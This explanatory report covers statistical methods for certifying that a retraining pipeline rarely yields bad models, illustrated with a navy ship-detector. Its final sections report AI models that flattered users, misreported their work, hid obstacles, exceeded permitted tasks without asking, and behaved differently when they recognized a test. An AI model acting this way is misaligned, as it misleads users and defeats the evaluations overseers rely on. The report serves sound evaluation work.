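No remedy makes every retrained model reliable in every condition, so an authority approving a training process needs to know how often it produces a bad model. Testers can estimate this by running the pipeline many times before approval and counting the failures. The result supports a claim that a new run has at least a stated probability of meeting the requirement.

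### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a ship-detection model counts as bad if it finds fewer than 90% of warships in haze, and p is the share of bad models among those the pipeline returns. One run produces a good model with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all produce good models with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, ten runs will all succeed 60% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that p is lower, but fifty-nine runs will all succeed only 4.8% of the time.

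To claim with confidence 1 − α that at most a share p of models are bad, the authority needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than α. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

The table shows how many retrainings this requires if none of them fails.

| Largest share of bad models | Runs for 90% confidence | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
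| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the largest share of bad models the claim allows. Here, 95% confidence means that if more than 5% of a pipeline's models are bad, a trial of 59 runs has less than a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim. Manufacturers use the same formula, called the success run theorem, to decide how many parts to inspect (Jose, 2023).

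Small trials support only weak guarantees. If twenty out of twenty retrained models are good, an authority can say with 95% confidence only that at most 14% of the pipeline's models are bad. If nineteen out of twenty are good, that limit rises to 22%. If the authority tests only one model and finds it good, the limit is 95%.

A single failure doesn't have to end the trial, but the authority must decide beforehand how many failures it will allow. Allowing one raises the requirement for the 5% claim from 59 runs to 93. If testers plan 59 runs, see one failure and only then extend the trial to 93, the pipeline gets a second chance to pass by luck. A pipeline that produces bad models 5% of the time would then have about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of less than 5%.

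The trial can also reject good pipelines. A pipeline that produces a bad model only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 runs. Using 93 runs and allowing one failure lowers its chance of rejection to 24%.

### Using the scores as well as the failures

A pass or fail result doesn't show how well each model did. Nuclear engineers use a version of the formula that works with scores. They simulate a reactor accident many times with different inputs to find a value that at least 95% of possible results will not exceed. According to *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a paper on such simulations, the highest result from 59 runs provides that value with 95% confidence. For the ship model, the lowest haze score from 59 retrainings would be a score that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the pipeline's models match or exceed.

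This bound tends to be pessimistic. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) warn in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that it can substantially overstate the level that 95% of results stay below. Suppose the ship models' haze scores average 93% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then 95% of the models score above 91.4%, but the lowest of 59 scores will typically be about 90.7%.

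If the authority assumes that the models' scores follow a bell curve, it needs fewer runs. With ten runs, it can subtract 2.9 standard deviations from the average score and claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 95% of models score above the result. If the ten scores average 93% with a standard deviation of one point, the result is 90.1%, which just meets the requirement.

However, the assumption can fail when a pipeline is underspecified. The BERT models that learned to use word order and those that ignored it formed two groups rather than one bell curve. Suppose 95% of ship models rely on hulls and find most anchored warships, while 5% rely on wakes and find hardly any. Ten runs have a 60% chance of missing the second group. If they do, their scores will be close together, and the calculation will give a high bound that 5% of later models fall far below. Using 59 runs requires no assumption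 about how the scores are distributed, so it is safer when nobody knows how the rare models behave.

### What the runs would cost

Suppose the ship model takes eight hours to train on one graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour. Fifty-nine runs would cost about $940, 299 runs about $4,800 and 2,995 runs about $48,000. An automated test that takes 200 seconds per model could score the 59 models in a little over three hours and the 2,995 in a week. Even the strictest row of the table is therefore affordable for a small classifier and a failure that stored images can reveal.

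Larger models cost more to retrain. At a hypothetical $1 million per run, 59 runs would cost $59 million, more than half the $99.7 million ceiling of the US Navy's mine-detection contract. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford even 11 runs per recipe for their Greek reasoning model. Ginjala and colleagues needed only one A100, a data-center graphics processor, for each run of their speech model, but they trained their main setup with only six seeds. If six models all meet a requirement, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 39% of models trained the same way would fail it.

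Ginjala and colleagues also calculated how many seeds a reliable comparison of two designs would need. For one measure of how unequally the speech model performs across accents, they calculated 94 seeds per design, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". They based this figure on the spread across only six runs, so they regard it as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The number needed also depends on the amount of training data, so a navy can't reuse a figure from another project.

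Flight trials make testing take much longer, even for a small model. If a failure shows up only in a two-month campaign at sea, testing 59 models one after another would take almost ten years.

Even with automated tests, a trial of 59 models requires more testing than examining each monthly update for two years. The certificate would start to save tests only after almost five years. A navy that uses one pipeline to produce 60 models a year for five seas would reach that point in about a year, provided the same failure rate applies in all five. In either case, the authority would lose the saving if it had to repeat the trial whenever the data changed.

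### When the later data differ

The formula assumes that future models come from the same source of variation as the trial models, and the monthly update can break this assumption. A trial on January's photographs might support an upper limit of 5% on the share of bad models, but if February's photographs create a new shortcut, 30% of the next models could be bad.

A better trial would imitate the monthly updates by training one model on the archived collection from each of the last 24 months. If all 24 models are good, the formula gives an upper limit of about 12% on the share of bad models for months like those. To reach 5%, the navy would need almost five years of archives, and the earliest photographs may show little about current conditions. Successive collections also share most of their images, so the months are not independent.

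Running several seeds on each month's data helps only with variation caused by the seeds. Suppose testers train five models on each of 12 monthly collections and all 60 are good. If failures depend only on the seed, the trial counts as 60 independent runs and limits the share of bad models to 5%. If failures depend only on the month's data, the five models from each month pass or fail together, so the trial counts as 12 runs and limits the share to 22%. The actual limit is probably between these two figures.

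Some months will also bring data unlike anything in the archive. Let h be the share of such months, and suppose that in the worst case every model trained in them is bad. If the trial has limited the share to p in ordinary months, the overall limit is

h + (1 − h)p.

With one such month a year and p at 5%, the limit is about 13%. Even if the pipeline never fails in ordinary months, the limit stays above 8%. More trial runs can lower p but not h, and an adversary that changes its camouflage in response to the navy's models can raise h.

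### When the trial tests miss the failure

The formula also assumes that testers recognize every bad model they produce. Similarly, when nobody in a drug trial reports a side effect, some may have gone undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

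Suppose the trial's tests catch a share s of bad models. A run then fails visibly with probability sp, and the authority needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − sp).

For the 5% claim at 95% confidence, tests that catch 80% of bad models raise the number of runs needed from 59 to 74. Tests that catch only 20% raise it to 299. If the trial contains no images of harbors and the bad models fail only on such images, the tests catch none of them and no number of runs is enough.

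A test can also raise false alarms by rejecting good models. If it rejects 10% of them, 59 good models will all pass only about once in 500 trials. The authority would have to either retest every rejected model on more images to learn whether it was bad, or use a formula that allows for false alarms.

### Adding an acceptance test to the monthly update

Suppose the trial has set an upper limit of 5% on the share of bad ship models, and the true share is exactly 5%. Over two years, the navy retrains the model 24 times. If it fields each one without further checks, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. To bring that chance down to 5% with trial runs alone, the authority would need about 1,400 runs without a failure before approval.

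The authority can instead combine the trial with an acceptance test on each new model, as in most of the precedents from other fields. Let m be the share of bad models that the test misses and f the share of good models that it wrongly rejects. If the team retrains until a model passes, the share of bad models among those it releases is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose the test misses 20% of bad models and rejects 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 new models, 50 are bad, and 10 of those pass. Of the 950 good models, 855 pass. About 1.2% of the models the navy releases are therefore bad, and the chance of fielding at least one bad model in 24 updates falls from 71% to 24%. The team needs about 28 training runs to get 24 models that pass.

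If the navy keeps the old model whenever a new one fails, instead of retraining, the chance is 21%. It would then skip about three of the 24 updates, which might leave the drone with an outdated model when it needs a current one.

An acceptance test helps only if bad models fail it more often than good ones. Suppose the test measures accuracy on familiar images, and bad models, which rely on wakes, pass as often as good models, which rely on hulls. Then even if the test rejects half of all candidates, 5% of released models are still bad, and the chance of releasing at least one bad model over two years stays at 71%. An in-distribution test may have this weakness when the pipeline is underspecified.

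The next table combines the two kinds of evidence. Its figures are based on three assumptions: the share of bad models is as high as the trial allows at 95% confidence, the acceptance test rejects 10% of good models, and the team retrains until a model passes. The last three columns give the chance of fielding at least one bad model in 24 updates.

| Trial runs without a failure | Share of bad models | No acceptance test | Test catches 80% | Test catches 95% |
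|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20% | over 99% | 73% | 28% |
| 59 | 5% | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| 299 | 1% | 21% | 5% | 1% |

A good acceptance test can replace many trial runs. The navy does better with 59 trial runs and a test that catches 95% of bad models than with 299 trial runs and no test.

The authority still needs evidence that the test catches as many bad models as its designers claim, and the success run formula applies here too. If testers try 14 bad models and the test rejects them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 80% of bad models. To claim with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, they need 59 bad models, all rejected. A pipeline that produces a bad model once in twenty runs would take about 280 runs to produce 14. Engineers could make bad models on purpose, for example by training on photographs in which every warship has a wake, but these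 may be easier to catch than the ones that arise by chance.

Retraining until a model passes is risky if the month's data cause the failures. Suppose February's photographs make every candidate bad, and the test has a 20% chance of passing each one. After three attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 49%, and if the team keeps going, one eventually will. The team should therefore look for the cause of a rejection before training again. An approved plan could also limit the number of attempts and keep the old model in service once the team reaches that limit.

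### Conditions nobody thought to test

The 80% in the ship example can apply only to known kinds of failure, such as those in haze or harbors. An authority could lower the average miss rate by adding more test conditions, and it could use failures in the field to help choose them. Each addition makes the next certificate more informative, but the navy learns of some of these failures only after relying on a bad model.

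### Reusing the same test images

Developers can also fit a model to the test without intending to. Each score reveals something about the test images, so a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score gradually adapts the pipeline to those images.

An extreme case shows how much information the scores can reveal. Suppose a program has to label 500 test photographs as showing a warship or not, and it submits 500 sets of random labels for scoring. By luck, some sets score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The program reverses the labels in every set that scored below 50%, then labels each photograph by majority vote across all the sets. The result will be right on about 79% of the test photographs but only about half of new ones.

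Real developers don't submit random labels, but submitting 20 candidates a month for two years would give them 480 scores. The US rules on operational testing reduce the danger by requiring an independent set of images that testers withhold from developers. Testers can reduce it further by reporting only whether each model passed. If a developer follows a fixed strategy and receives k pass-or-fail results, there are fewer than 2ᵏ models it could submit across all possible sequences of results. The bound from learning theory, √[(ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n], therefore still holds with |F| = 2ᵏ, as long as the developers know nothing else about the test images.

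For 24 monthly tests on 10,000 images, with δ at 0.05, the bound on how far any model's true error rate exceeds its measured one is 3.1 percentage points. If the developers had chosen all 24 models without learning any results, the bound would be 1.8 points. With only 500 images, the bound for 24 pass or fail results rises to 14 points. The bound is a worst case, but small test sets do lose reliability faster with reuse, and the images of rare conditions usually form a small set. Testers can slow this loss by adding new images each month and retiring old ones.

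### Too few rare examples

Suppose the navy has only 20 photographs of warships at anchor, and a model must label at least 18 correctly to pass. If bad models label 80% of such photographs correctly and good ones label 95% correctly, the test will pass 21% of bad models and reject 8% of good ones. These are nearly the error rates in the 24% example, so a test of only 20 images can be useful when good and bad models differ greatly.

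The test is much less useful for models close to the pass mark. A model that finds 88% of anchored warships doesn't meet a 90% requirement, but it will pass this test 56% of the time. To distinguish models that find 88% from models that find 92%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, testers would need about 600 photographs of anchored warships. If one patrol photograph in a thousand shows one, they would have to search about 600,000 photographs.

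The acceptance test needs a separate pass mark for each important condition, and enough images of that condition to make the mark meaningful. If rare and common images are scored together, a model could miss every anchored warship with almost no effect on its total score. But adding pass marks means more good models will be wrongly rejected. If a good model has a 2% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it has an 18% chance of failing at least one.

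### Showing that a new recipe is better

A developer who wants to change an approved pipeline has to show that the new version does at least as well as the old. Chance differences between runs make this harder, as Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) found for medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They extended Christodoulou and colleagues' calculation of the probability that the method with the higher measured score is no better than the other.

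One of their two models covers segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or a tumor. A Dice score from 0 to 1 measures how well the outline overlaps with the correct one. For two methods A and B tested on n images, the original calculation uses the squared standard error

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B) / n,

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores across images, and r is the correlation between the methods' scores. Sanchez and colleagues add δ_A² + δ_B², in which each δ is the standard deviation between runs of one method with different seeds. Testing on more images shrinks the first part toward zero but leaves the second unchanged.

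They set δ at 0.01, or one percentage point, based on earlier studies that had found values from 0.2 to 2.4 points. With their other settings and 1,000 test images, this raises the lead method A needs to keep the chance of a false claim below 5% from about 0.8 points to 2.5. Even with unlimited images, method A would need a lead of about 2.3 points, and a one-point lead would have a 24% chance of pointing to the wrong method.

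Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that developers need a lead of more than three points to be confident. For classification, they found that even a six-point lead was not enough on test sets with fewer than 300 images. The exact thresholds are less certain, because Sanchez and colleagues took the variation between seeds from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases. Part of that variation was probably test noise, which the first part of the formula already counts. They acknowledge that they may overstate the problem for large test sets, but suggest that the variation may remain large within particular groups of patients.

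This calculation matters more for approving a recipe than for approving a finished model. The variation between seeds is irrelevant when the navy is choosing between the February and March files, because it will field exactly the weights it tested. But if it wants to know whether March's new recipe will keep producing better models, it has tested only one of the models that recipe can produce. With unlimited test images, training ten models with each recipe and comparing the averages would reduce the smallest convincing lead from 2.3 points to about 0.7.

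### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed, including stored sets of questions on mathematics, coding and personality, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.

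None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial went well. In the acceptance-test formula, m was close to one for this failure, although the same tests may have worked well for others. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and agreed to block a release over behavior problems even when the other measurements look good.

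The cause may have been the changed recipe rather than the random seed. The update combined several changes, including a new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data and better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report rerunning the old and new recipes with several seeds, so we can't estimate from this case how much chance contributed. The case does show that approving each change to a pipeline separately is not enough to approve the combination.

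The earlier version was ready, so restoring it took only about 24 hours. Many people were using ChatGPT, and the problem was clear within two days of the full release. A patrol drone's operators would probably take longer to notice missed warships, because there might be nobody to tell them the ships were there.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions.

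The update had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, so a test that measured only completed tasks might have favored the new version. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression. Here too, a change in the training recipe may explain the regression, but comparing one finished version with another cannot separate the effect of such a change from the effect of the random seed.

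In this case the acceptance tests measured the behavior that had worsened, and the company was willing to reject the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving the first version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A navy that releases a model every month would miss about two updates during such a delay.

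The successor passed, but with a related weakness. According to OpenAI's published safety assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will miss more bad models than before, and testers would have to remeasure the test's miss rate for each new version.
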